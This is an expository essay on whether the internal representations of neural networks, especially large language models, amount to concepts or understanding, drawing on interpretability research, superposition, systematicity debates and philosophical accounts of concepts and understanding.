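# Whether the internal representations of neural networks amount to concepts or understanding

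## The question and how a trained network holds information

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers adjusted during training, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. The best-known networks today are large language models, which learn from text and produce text. After training, some of a model's internal states respond to a particular city, language or mood wherever it appears in a text. Some philosophers, linguists and computer scientists consider these states concepts, or close to it, and think that a model which has them understands part of what it writes about. Others think that the model repeats the statistics of its training text and that its readers supply the understanding.

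Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. The model correctly continued with "Austin".

Two explanations fit the model's answer. The model may have met this sentence or similar ones in training and stored the pattern that "Austin" tends to follow such words. The answer would then be a *statistical echo*, drawn from memorised text or surface word patterns, with nothing in the model that mirrors the geography. Or "Dallas" may have set off an internal state that stands for Texas, which the model combined with the request for a capital to reach "Austin". That state would be a *representation*, meaning an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses because it carries that information.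 The answer is the same either way, so choosing between the explanations means examining the model's internal states, which requires some idea of what a network contains.

### What there is to look at inside a model

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network receives a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next, a task called next-token prediction. Training compares this output with the token that did come next and calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. If the next token was "Austin" and the network gave it a probability of 0.6, the penalty is 0.51; at 0.9 it would be 0.11. The procedure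 then shifts the network's numbers slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over a very large body of text.

A network's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training ends. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes by applying those weights to a particular prompt, so they differ from prompt to prompt. What a model has learned about Texas in general is stored in its weights, but whether it is representing Texas as it processes a particular sentence depends on its activations. The list of activations that one layer computes for a given input is an *activation vector*.

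Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that works through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the design in terms that later research has largely kept. The model holds one vector for each token, called the *residual stream*. It starts as a fixed list of numbers for that token, regardless of context. Each layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the earlier layers added. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

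The layers are of two kinds, attention layers and multi-layer perceptrons. Attention layers move information from the stream of one token into the stream of a later one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) illustrates this with the word "bank", whose starting vector is ambiguous until attention adds information from "water", "mud" and "fish" nearby. Multi-layer perceptrons work on each position separately. In the Dallas prompt, the prediction comes from the stream at the word "is", so anything the model does with "Dallas" or "capital" has to reach that position through attention.

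The working assumption of most of the research is that if a stream does hold something about Texas, it holds it as a direction. The activation vector can be pictured as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has numbers. A *feature* is a direction in that space that corresponds to some property or thing in the input, and the further the arrow extends that way, the more strongly the feature is active. When several features are active at once, their arrows add. A later layer reads a feature by taking the inner product of the activation vector with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and summing the results. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this takes little computation, since one layer can do it in a single step. They also stress that the idea of features as directions is a substantive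 hypothesis about networks and could have been false.

A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but a language model must represent far more than *n* features. *Superposition* means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly, which makes the features interfere with one another. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses the standard test, which counts two features as interfering whenever the inner product of their directions is not zero.

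A small case shows how this works. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained little networks to squeeze five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When every feature was usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours. Take three of the five and call them Texas, opera and granite:

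| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| Texas | (1, 0) |
| opera | (0.31, 0.95) |
| granite | (−0.81, 0.59) |

Suppose the input involves Texas alone, at strength 1. The activation vector is then (1, 0). Reading off Texas gives 1, but reading off opera gives 0.31, although the input contains no opera. The network can filter out this false reading. In the set-up *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes, the recovery step adds a constant to each reading and sets any negative result to zero. With a constant of −0.4, Texas comes out at 0.6 and opera at 0.

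When Texas and granite occur together, their arrows add up to (0.19, 0.59), which points exactly along the opera direction. Opera now reads 0.62 and passes the filter, which removes Texas and granite because they read only 0.19 each. The network therefore registers only opera, which was absent. A better filter would not help, because a moderately strong opera would produce the same vector.

Networks can tolerate this interference because most features are absent from most texts. If two unrelated features each appear in one input in a hundred, they appear together in one in ten thousand. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains that interference from a single active feature grows in proportion to how often features occur, while interference from two active at once grows with the square of that frequency, so the second, more damaging kind is very uncommon when features are rare. High-dimensional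 spaces also help, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another, within a fixed tolerance, grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Superposition makes it harder to find a state that stands for Texas. Probably no single neuron (one entry in a layer's activation vector) does so, because each neuron takes part in many features. A positive reading along the Texas direction is also weaker evidence than it looks, since other active features may have produced it. Superposition is well demonstrated in toy networks but is still a working hypothesis, though a well-supported one, for large language models.

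### The case for an echo

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how those forms combine in its training data, without reference to meaning. They pointed out that models of the time, such as BERT, did well on tests of language understanding but much worse once researchers removed accidental cues from the test items. They also argued that language pairs form with meaning, and that a model trained only on form has nothing from which to learn meaning. In their view, the output seems coherent because human readers cannot help interpreting fluent text as the product of somebody's intentions. As Lin (2026) notes in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, this was one strand of a broader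 critique of the scale, data and social harms of these systems, and the slogan has since become much more widely known than the argument.

The simplest mechanism by which stitching could produce correct answers is the n-gram model, which predicts a word by counting what followed the same few words before. Beckmann and Queloz use the opening "The best pet is a". Suppose those five words appear 200 times in a body of text, followed by "dog" 120 times, "cat" 60 times and something else 20 times. The model gives "dog" a probability of 120/200, or 0.6, and "cat" 0.3. The model has no information about animals beyond these counts.

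Such models typically looked back five words or fewer, which is not enough in the Dallas case. The last five words of the prompt are "the state containing Dallas is". They don't include "capital", so the model would have to make the same prediction if the question had been about the state's governor. A defender of the echo view can reply that transformers can count in more flexible ways. Elhage and colleagues showed in 2021 that a transformer with no layers can at best learn which token follows which ("Obama" after "Barack"), and that one attention layer adds patterns with a gap, in which C becomes more likely if A occurred somewhere earlier and the current token is B. The contributions of different patterns add up.

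That is enough to get Dallas right. For example, an earlier "capital" might add 2 points each to Austin, Sacramento and Paris, while an earlier "Dallas" adds 2 points to Austin and 3 to Houston, because texts about Dallas mention both. Austin ends up with 4 points, Houston with 3 and the other capitals with 2. The model answers "Austin" without anything in it ever standing for Texas. The figures are made up, but the mechanism is real, and a network with dozens of layers could hold a vast number of such patterns, many far subtler. In the version of the echo view worth taking seriously, the model can produce sentences nobody has written before, but none of its internal structure matches the structure of the subject.

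In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block had already imagined an extreme case. A team of programmers writes down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's contributions are all sensible, and a machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine picks a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line, continuing this way for the hour. It would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". In his view, the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compared the machine to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other.

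Block estimated that his machine would need to store something like 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe, so it could not be built. He needed it only to be logically possible, because his target was the claim that intelligence simply *is* a capacity for sensible replies. His argument seems to work against that claim, but it does not carry over to actual networks. GPT-3 has about 10^11 weights, so it cannot be consulting such a list. It must compress, and whether it understands depends a good deal on what the compression consists of. Block also mentioned a smaller machine, with a modest stock of stored conversations and a set of tricks to cover the gaps, which is much closer to what present-day sceptics suspect networks of being.

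Block thought he had shown that good answers are not sufficient for intelligence, and that it matters how a system arrives at them. He did not conclude that machines cannot be intelligent, or that an intelligent machine must work as people do. He allowed that Martians with quite different inner workings could be as intelligent as humans.

### The case for something more

The same training procedure also suggests the opposing view, that predicting text really well might require modeling its causes. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of an interview transcript in which a physics student asks a professor a question and the professor thinks for a while before replying. Predicting the reply means predicting what the professor thought, which depends on what the professor knows and how it applies to the question. If the answer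 was new to physics, a model can't retrieve it from stored text. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made the general claim in a 2023 interview that The New Atlantis reprints in part in *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality".

The argument depends on what counts as predicting "well". Most of the words in the professor's reply are grammar, stock phrases and textbook material, and a network can greatly reduce its penalty by learning those before it needs any physics. So the argument shows that, at some level of accuracy, modelling the source of a text would help a network predict it. It doesn't show whether a given network has reached that level, or whether it got there by modelling the source or by accumulating patterns.

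How a network was trained also does not establish that it lacks understanding. The penalty depends only on the network's output probabilities. A network that gives "Austin" 0.9 by way of an internal state for Texas and one that gives it 0.9 by adding up word associations receive the same penalty of 0.11, so training does not directly favour either. Keller and Eisenmann compare training to evolution, which selects only for survival and reproduction but has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, draws on predictive coding, the neuroscientific theory that the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input. If that theory is right, learning by prediction cannot by itself rule out understanding, or people would lack it too. Neither comparison shows that language models have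 developed understanding. Brains predict light, sound and the effects of their own movements, which are rather different from text.

The training objective does constrain which distinctions a network learns. Beckmann and Queloz observe that a network will learn to distinguish two things, say the Golden Gate Bridge and the Brooklyn Bridge, only if the distinction improves its predictions somewhere. A researcher can infer from this which distinctions to expect, but not how the network draws them. Most models in use are also no longer trained only on next-token prediction. After that stage, as Lin explains, developers adjust the same weights with example instructions and human ratings of the model's answers. This further training changes behaviour a great deal, but it also mostly scores outputs, so researchers still cannot infer the mechanism from the objective.

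The two explanations of the Dallas answer can both be partly right. When Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found that a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a more direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin both contributed to the answer. Their methods gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so this is evidence that the route through Texas exists in one model on one prompt, not a measure of how common such routes are. But it suggests that "is it an echo or does it understand?" is a poor question to ask about language models as a class. Beckmann and Queloz also conclude that one should ask which mechanism a particular model uses on a particular task.

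### The order of the judgement

Put that way, the question can be answered in steps. The first is to choose a standard, preferably before seeing any results, because "concept" and "understanding" have several reasonable meanings and a result can satisfy one but not another. The next is to find a candidate pattern in the activations. It should be present when Texas is relevant, whether or not the word appears, and the statistics of neighbouring words should not already explain it.

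After finding a candidate representation, a researcher can test whether the model uses it by changing it. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This test comes early because researchers can set aside a candidate if altering it changes nothing.

The next tests are progressively stricter. One is whether the state supports predictions about how things change. Experiments on Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on lists of moves in a board game, examined this question. The test also covers whether the state captures the law that governs those changes or only their usual course. Another test is whether the state adapts when the prompt introduces something new, such as a story in which Texas has moved its capital to Houston. A third is generality, meaning that the same procedure should also work for Oakland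 and for a town that hardly anyone has written about. A fourth is coherence, since a model that names Austin as the capital of Texas and a moment later places Austin in Oklahoma has at best a fragment of what a person has.

The question of what a state is about comes last because it is easier to assess once it is clear what the state does. On some views, a state could pass all of these tests and still concern only the word "Texas" and its relations to other words, not the place. John Searle's Chinese room and Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's octopus are thought experiments designed to raise this worry.

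## Deciding what would count as a concept

Lindsey and colleagues found a state in Claude 3.5 Haiku that represents Texas and helps produce the answer "Austin". Whether that state is a concept depends on what concepts require, which philosophers disagree about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines a concept as a mental representation that refers to something in the world and serves as a recombinable element of deliberate conscious thought. Under that definition, we couldn't say that a network has concepts without first settling whether machines are conscious. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) uses a less demanding account, which ties concepts to abilities and requires neither mental states nor consciousness. That account is a more useful starting point here because experiments can provide evidence about whether a network meets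 it. Readers who think concepts require consciousness can treat the requirements below as everything else a concept needs.

### What a single concept has to do

The philosopher Ruth Millikan (1998), in *A common structure for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds*, treats the ability to reidentify a thing under many conditions as central to having a concept of it. An animal gains from remembering what it learned about milk only if it can tell when it has met milk again. But things show different properties on different occasions. Sugar is sweet only in the mouth, and a cat scratches only when disturbed. Millikan imagines someone who stores "yogurt is good to eat" under a mental heart symbol and "there is yogurt in the refrigerator" under a mental diamond symbol, and who stays hungry because nothing connects the two facts.

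Beckmann and Queloz discuss a good candidate for this kind of recognition in a language model. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that became active for the Golden Gate Bridge's name, for descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", for text about the bridge in other languages and for pictures of it. Its strongest activations came only when the bridge was present, so it was not a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general.

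The yogurt example requires more than recognition. What a thinker learns about a thing under one guise must also be available under another. One could test this by telling a model something new about Eric Blair and then asking about George Orwell, Blair's pen name. A feature that responds to both names would make success more likely but would not guarantee it. Millikan (2025), in *Unicepts*, describes two ways a thinker's store of information can go wrong. A store is equivocal if it merges several things, as "weight" did before people distinguished weight from mass. Stores are redundant if a thinker has two for one thing, as people did for Venus when they thought the morning star and the evening star were different objects. A network could have either fault. It would have the first, for instance, if it used one feature for both Georgia the state and Georgia the country.

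Another requirement for having a concept is being able to use it when what it refers to is absent. English speakers hear /r/ and /l/ as different categories, but the Open Encyclopedia does not count this as having concepts of the two sounds, since a hearer can sort the sounds without being able to think about them. Elisabeth Camp argued in 2009 that conceptual thought must be independent of the present stimulus. For example, someone with a concept of water can think about it in a desert while deciding where to dig.

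It is unclear what absence means for a language model. No text contains Texas itself, so the nearest thing to a stimulus is the word "Texas". The Dallas prompt meets a weak version of the requirement of absence, because that word does not occur in it. But "Dallas" does, and a sceptic could say that the model's internal state is still a reaction to a word. A stronger test would use a problem that requires Texas for its solution but whose prompt contains nothing closely associated with Texas.

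A concept should also play some role in inference. If a parrot says "red" in front of red things but draws no conclusion from it, not even that the thing has a colour, most people would hesitate to credit it with the concept. Räz counts links such as "a cat is an animal" and "a cat usually has fur" as part of possessing the meaning of a concept. The opposing view, atomism, allows the concept of a watch to play an "almost arbitrarily bizarre role" in someone's inferences and still be the concept of a watch, according to *Atomism Pluralism and Conceptual Content* (2020). Atomists reasonably argue that if inferences made a concept what it is, every change of theory would produce a new concept, and a child and an adult who both said "whale" would mean different things.

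The Open Encyclopedia distinguishes a concept from a *conception*, the information a thinker uses to categorise and reason about the thing. Two people can then share the concept of a whale while believing quite different things about whales. For networks, it seems reasonable to require that a state support some relevant inferences, but no particular list of them. The Texas state supports at least one, when it combines with the request for a capital. More inferences would make a stronger case, and possession of a concept can come in degrees. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, gives the example of a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones.

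Finally, it must be possible to misapply a concept. When Millikan's mother was three, her father came home one night without his beard, and she insisted that he was Uncle Albert. She was mistaken because "Uncle Albert" still referred only to her uncle. If such mistakes were impossible, a state would stand for whatever triggered it.

Räz shows why it is hard to tell when a network has misapplied a concept. Where people see a plane in an image, a classifier may register a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Suppose the same state becomes active for a polished metal pipe with fins. That is an error if the state stands for planes, but correct if it stands for shiny tubes, and examples of planes alone cannot show which it stands for. Deciding requires an account of how a state gets its content, which is discussed in the section on whether representations are about the world. Beckmann and Queloz mention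 a possible case of misapplication. When researchers forced the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the bridge. This is weak evidence, because the researchers produced the error. It would be stronger evidence if the model mistook another orange bridge for the Golden Gate without any intervention.

### Combining concepts in new ways

The requirement that has drawn the most argument about networks is that concepts can be recombined. Gareth Evans stated it in 1982 as the *generality constraint*. Someone who can think that Dallas is hot and that Oakland is coastal must also be able to think that Oakland is hot and that Dallas is coastal, even though Dallas is nowhere near the sea. If a thinker could think "Dallas is hot" and nothing else about Dallas, we would have no reason to find a concept of Dallas in that thought, because it might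 be a single undivided response.

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn built a similar observation into an argument against neural networks as theories of the mind. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) gives the example that anybody who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this *systematicity*. A system of symbols accounts for it easily, because it represents the first sentence by placing symbols for three people in the slots of a symbol for introducing, and can represent the second by rearranging the same symbols. A network can represent the first sentence with any pattern of activations, even one with no part that stands for Ann. The network may still turn out to be systematic, but the fact that it is a network does not explain why. Fodor and Pylyshyn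 did allow that networks might *implement* a mind whose workings are symbolic, as *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) recounts.

If a network represents "Ann saw Bill" by adding a vector for Ann, one for seeing and one for Bill, it gets the same vector for "Bill saw Ann". Paul Smolensky, who rejected Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion but accepted their challenge, proposed combining each person with a role using a *tensor product*, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. Let Ann be (1, 0) and Bill (0, 1), and let the role of seer be (1, 0) and that of seen (0, 1). Ann as seer is then (1, 0, 0, 0) and Bill as seen is (0, 0, 0, 1), which add up to (1, 0, 0, 1). "Bill saw Ann" is (0, 1, 1, 0). The two sentences now have different vectors, and a later layer can compute who saw whom.

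So a network can have representations with parts that it recombines, but whether training produces them is a separate question. Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge a weakness in the symbolic explanation too, since one can design a symbol system that allows only Ann in the first slot, although it needs a more complicated rule. Symbols therefore make systematicity the default but don't guarantee it. A network that has to compress its training data might have a comparable reason to reuse parts, though this would have to be shown case by case.

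Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published the best-known reply in *Nature* in 2023. They trained a transformer on a long series of tiny invented languages, each with four words for coloured discs and three words for operations on neighbouring discs. For example, "blicket" might mean "repeat the previous disc three times". Each training item gave the network some translated phrases and one phrase to translate. In the test, one disc word appeared only on its own among the examples. Given that "kiki" meant a red disc and "dax blicket" meant three blue ones, the network had to translate "kiki blicket" as three red ones. Lake and Baroni gave people the same kind of task and argued that a network trained this way matched human systematicity.

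Goodale and Mascarenhas disagree with Lake and Baroni. They found that the trained network struggled with rules even slightly outside its narrow training range. Operations in training never produced more than eight discs, so the range included repeating a disc five times but not nine. The network also behaved unsystematically on many problems of the kind it had trained on. Finally, they object that Lake and Baroni never explained why their method should guarantee systematicity, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for.

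That last objection matters a great deal for a theory of the human mind, but less for deciding whether a particular network has concepts. A network that recombines its representations does so whether or not anyone could have predicted it. The observed failures are more damaging, but they come from a network trained only on artificial languages of this kind, so they are weak evidence about large language models.

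For language models, the relevant ability is *binding*, or attaching the right property to the right thing. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tested it in 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion weights. Each prompt randomly paired eight nouns with eight action words, added 64 random tokens as a distraction, and then asked for the action word paired with one of the nouns. The pairings were new in every prompt, so the models could not answer from word associations in their training text. Qwen2.5-14B got 97.9 per cent right and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 94.3 per cent. The other 14 models each failed on 63 to 178 of 200 test prompts.

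A simple echo cannot explain the two high scores. The low scores are harder to interpret, since a person could lose track of eight arbitrary pairs after a burst of noise and still have concepts. All these models are also small by the standards of late 2026, and the trend among them suggests that the failures come more from the weaker models' limitations than from the design.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found signals of three ways in which language models retrieve such pairings. Asked "Who filled a cup with beer?", a model can find the person by where the pair stood in the list, by the word "beer", or by a pointer directly to the person. In one experiment, the researchers stopped the final position from drawing on the queried word and the word after it, and accuracy fell from 98 per cent to 6. These mechanisms look unlike the slots of a symbol system, but they can link words that have never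 occurred together, which is the part of Evans's constraint that a binding test can check. Such a test cannot show whether the model can use the new combination, for example to infer that a coastal Dallas would have a harbour.

### Internal particulars and abilities

Philosophers disagree over whether concepts are internal states or abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes the view that concepts are mental representations as the default in cognitive science. According to Stainton and Viger (2000), Fodor required any theory of concepts to treat them as "mental particulars", meaning individual items in a thinker's head. On the view that concepts are abilities, having the concept of a cat is just being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain conclusions about them.

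Michael Dummett defended the view that concepts are abilities with a regress argument. If we explain someone's grasp of a word by a further word in the mind, we then have to explain their grasp of the second word. Defenders of representations reply that abilities need explaining too, and that an account without inner states explains little about how thinking proceeds or how people can think an unlimited number of thoughts. Some philosophers instead identify concepts with abstract meanings that thinkers grasp. To apply this view to a network, we would still have to explain what grasping a meaning involves, which leads back to states and abilities.

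The two views can lead to different verdicts on the same network. Ravulapalli and colleagues also trained a *probe*, a simple predictor that reads a property off a model's activations, and applied it to prompts that the model had got wrong. Across the 14 models with enough failures to measure, the probe recovered the correct pairing in about 32 per cent of these prompts, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing among the eight tasks in the prompt. For OPT-1.3B, the figure was 65 per cent. To check that the probe was not just picking up a recent word, the researchers kept the list fixed and changed which noun the prompt asked about. In 15 of the 16 models, the probe's reading followed the noun more often than expected by chance.

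When OPT-1.3B fails in this way, its activations contain the correct pairing, but the model names a different task. Someone who looks for internal particulars can say that the network represents the pairing but fails to express it. Someone who looks for abilities will say that it could not tell which task belonged to which noun. This dispute is strictly about a combination of concepts, but the same split can arise over a single concept.

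Both sides can soften their verdict. Millikan points out that people who know how to walk still sometimes trip, so a system can have an ability and still fail many times. But information that a model never uses is not a representation in the sense adopted here. The researchers found that pushing activations towards the probe's reading raised accuracy in all eight models they tried, which suggests that the information was at least usable. A later section covers how to test whether a model uses it.

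The verdicts can also split the other way, when a system has the disposition but not the corresponding representation. Daniel Dennett described a chess computer that can sensibly be said to think it should get its queen out early, although its program contains no representation with that content. The two positions can also be close, as Millikan's view shows. Margolis and Laurence (2019), in *Notes to Concepts*, explain that they had once listed her as a defender of the abilities view, then moved her to the other camp because the abilities she has in mind are abilities to produce and use representations. A combined standard suits networks well. It requires both an internal state and the ability to use it, and it makes a case like OPT-1.3B's a partial success.

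### Whether a concept has to be a human one

None of these demands involves people. Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, so "smartphone" is a human concept now but was not a century ago. Christopher Peacocke, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that there may be concepts humans will never acquire because of their intellectual limits. If he is right, a network could have concepts that no person shares.

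People also differ in how they divide up the world. Räz describes research by Zaslavsky and colleagues on how speakers of different languages name the same set of colour chips. The languages differ mainly in how many colour terms they use, and the researchers closely matched their naming systems by assuming that each language balances accuracy and economy efficiently. A network under a different pressure to compress might form different boundaries that are equally justified.

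Image classifiers provide the clearest evidence that networks learn non-human concepts. In a well-known demonstration from 2014, a classifier labelled a picture of a panda as a gibbon after researchers added noise too faint for people to notice. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019, as Freiesleben reports, that such networks partly rely on patterns that people do not use but that predict correctly in ordinary images, such as textures typical of sweaters. Errors like the panda one therefore need not mean that the classifier learned something defective. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and speculates that there are more useful non-human concepts than human ones.

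Researchers are likely to underestimate the share of non-human concepts, because most of their methods start from human labels. Network dissection, for example, compares the image region that activates a unit with regions that people have labelled "wheel" or "grass", so it cannot find a category that is missing from its list of labels. Even the matches it finds are often loose. It counts an overlap of 4 per cent as a match, and the best examples its developers showed in 2017 reached about 30 per cent. In a network called ResNet, only about a quarter of the listed concepts matched any unit, while as many as 37 units matched "airplane". These figures are evidence that networks do not store human concepts in single units, but directions across many units might match better.

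AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is an especially useful case because it had no human games to imitate. McGrath and colleagues (2021) probed the network for a broad range of concepts that human players use. AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* quotes their finding that AlphaZero acquired human chess knowledge as it trained. Humans and AlphaZero, two very different kinds of learner, thus came to track some of the same things, presumably because those things matter in chess. But the researchers again searched only for human concepts, so their work could not show how much else AlphaZero had learned.

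Agreement with people is less surprising in language models. Their training text already uses human categories, and a model that learns to predict the text will pick up many of them. The way these models arrange words internally may even reflect relations that people see, such as those between colours, according to the Open Encyclopedia, which cites research from 2022. But some of their internal states group things in unfamiliar ways. Templeton and colleagues found one in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes, and they labelled it "transit infrastructure". A person can understand that grouping but might not have come up with it.

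An internal state can still be a concept if it doesn't match the researcher's label, but relying on the label is then risky. If an internal state labelled "Texas" covered ranching and oil country across several American states, the label would work for Dallas but mislead anyone who relied on it for a town in Oklahoma.

| Demand | Test that bears on it | Result that would count against the state |
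|---|---|---|
| Recognising one thing under many guises | Vary the name, language or description; teach a fact under one name and ask under another | It follows one wording, or the new fact does not carry over |
| Use in the absence of the thing | Set a problem that needs the thing but contains no word closely tied to it | It appears only after the usual trigger words |
| A role in inference | Change the state and check whether the related conclusions change | The conclusions stay the same |
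| Possibility of misapplication | Look for unforced errors, using cases that separate rival labels such as "plane" and "shiny tube" | No label separates correct activations from mistaken ones |
| Free recombination | Pair things and properties at random, then change only which thing the question concerns | Answers follow familiar pairings or word order |
| Sharing a human category (optional) | Compare its boundaries with people's judgements, including on unusual cases | It matches on typical cases and diverges elsewhere |

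## Deciding what would count as understanding

Someone can have the concept of inflation and use it correctly in conversation without understanding why prices rise. Similarly, a network might have a concept of Texas but understand very little about Texas. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) surveys the arguments over whether these models understand language, and the situations it describes, "in any humanlike sense". According to Keller and Eisenmann, Mitchell and Krakauer characterise understanding as causal knowledge about concepts and the relations among them. The survey offers no test, but concludes that researchers need to define different modes of understanding, and that a machine's may differ from a person's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the field as "deeply divided".

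People who disagree about whether a model understands often have different questions in mind. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and they want any claim about it to specify both. The system might be GPT-4 alone, GPT-4 with internet access, or GPT-4 with a person who tells it how to break a problem into steps. The target might be English syntax or the meanings of English words. In the Dallas example, the system is Claude 3.5 Haiku answering immediately, without a search tool, and the target is which cities and capitals belong to which states, so the result has no bearing on whether the model understands how a state government works.

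A claim that a system understands something also needs an account of what understanding is. On a *model-based* account, a system understands something because of its internal states, such as representations that preserve the structure of what is understood. On an *ability-based* account, understanding consists in what the system can do. Either account can also require the system to have the right causal history or certain conscious experiences.

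### A table against a formula

Chen and colleagues compare two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One, LOOK-UP, stores a table of observed distances. The other, EQUATION, computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity. On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right and EQUATION 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air resistance, which affects the observed distances.

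If understanding just means scoring well on the test, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better than EQUATION. On a model-based account, EQUATION understands them better because it represents how distance depends on time, while LOOK-UP stores only pairs of numbers.

Now suppose someone asks both systems how far an object falls in 2.5 seconds, a time missing from the table. EQUATION returns ½ × 9.8 × 2.5², or 30.6 metres, and LOOK-UP returns nothing. The model-based verdict stays the same because neither system has changed internally. The ability-based verdict switches to EQUATION if the account counts success on new cases as part of the ability.

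| Account | Verdict on the original test | Verdict after the missing time |
|---|---|---|
| Ability, judged by the score on that test | LOOK-UP | LOOK-UP, since that score has not changed |
| Ability, including success on new cases | Undecided | EQUATION |
| Internal model | EQUATION | EQUATION |
| Added demand about history | LOOK-UP may understand falls in air if its entries are real measurements; a claim that EQUATION understands gravity depends on where the formula came from | The same |
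| Added demand about experience | None | None |

The missing time is a fairly easy test, because a table that averaged neighbouring entries would nearly pass it. Without air, an object falls 19.6 metres in 2 seconds and 44.1 metres in 3, and the average, 31.9, is about 4 per cent too high for the distance at 2.5 seconds. A fall on the Moon is a harder test. Gravity there is about a sixth as strong, so every entry in the table is wrong, but the formula needs only a new value of g. It is then more accurate than on Earth, because the Moon has no air.

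### Why neither account works well alone

In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) defend a definition of understanding based purely on ability. They define a subject by a set of questions, with a probability for each question and a score between 0 and 1 for each answer. A system understands the subject if its average score reaches a pass mark, such as 0.7, and it almost never gives a ridiculous answer (one that scores 0). For a 95 per cent chance of answering 100 questions without a ridiculous answer, it can give one at most about once in 2,000 questions. "I don't know" often earns a low score, but it can be the best reply to a few questions, such as an unsolved problem.

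Both falling-object systems could reach 0.7 on the original test, so the verdict would depend on how they fail. EQUATION's errors would mostly be distances that are somewhat too long. LOOK-UP would pass if it returned "I don't know" for times it has no entry for and that reply earned some credit, but not if it returned arbitrary numbers. In 2024, Leyton-Brown and Shoham judged that the language models of the time met the definition for small subjects such as capital cities but not for demanding ones.

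The definition of understanding follows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's principle that two concepts with the same practical consequences are the same concept. By this definition, if a system answers as well as something that understands, looking inside it would reveal nothing more about whether it understands.

Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, objects that good answers are weaker evidence of understanding when they come from a machine. We know that children's brains are similar to adults', so a child who passes a psychological test probably does so in roughly the way an adult does. We have no such knowledge about a language model, and its training text covers much of the internet. Grzankowski compares such models to Clever Hans, a horse that tapped its hoof fourteen times when asked for 7 × 2 but was responding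 to unintentional cues from its handler and the crowd.

Someone who defines understanding by abilities can reply that Hans would have failed a better test, in which he could see nobody who knew the answer. That seems right, but somebody had to suspect that Hans was relying on cues before designing that test. Examining a language model's mechanism is often the best way to find out which further tests the model might fail.

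Model-based accounts have the opposite problem. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who often misapplies it. Most people would hesitate to say this person understands the law. It therefore seems reasonable to combine the two accounts, as with concepts, and require both a suitable internal structure and the ability to use it on new cases.

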